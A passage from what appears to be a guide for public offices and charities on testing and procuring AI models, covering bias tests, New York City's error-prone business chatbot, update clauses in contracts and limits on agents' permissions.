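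Testing can make up for some of the missing answers. An office that wants a model to summarise letters from the public can run it on a few hundred old letters and have staff check the summaries. To test for unequal treatment without knowing the training data, it can change only the name in a letter and see whether the summary changes. CDT reports that New York City's chatbot for small businesses, released in October 2023, sometimes described illegal practices as permissible, including discrimination by landlords. The city could have looked for such errors by asking the chatbot questions that city lawyers had already answered.

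As with the county's software, testing can't show whether the developer gathered its data ethically, so the organisation has to get an answer from the developer, choose another model or accept that it doesn't know.

Test results also go out of date when the developer updates the model. TechTonic Justice advises buyers to check whether the contract lets them demand changes and hold the seller accountable. A buyer could also ask for notice of updates. A charity with a standard subscription has little power to negotiate any of this, but it could share its test results, including any errors it finds, with other charities. This would be useful because, as Hartman and colleagues note, when many applications reuse a few foundation models, they all inherit the same defects.

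An agent's permissions matter as much as its model. One office might let an agent draft letters for staff to check, while another lets the same agent send the letters itself and stop payments. Tests of the model alone can't show which arrangement is safe, so the practitioner has to apply the tree's questions to the whole arrangement, including the staff who can interrupt the agent.

The practice exercise at the National Academies symposium shows one way to divide this work. The organisers had participants address the engineers developing the language model, the media company buying it and the journalist using it. One group wanted the engineers to make the model's sources traceable, while another wanted users to check its output against a second, non-AI source. A participant added that talking to the developer would have helped the group understand what the model could do. Someone using the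 AAAS tree for a bought-in model could likewise note beside each question who can answer it. An important question that nobody will answer is a reason to delay the project or restrict what the system can do.
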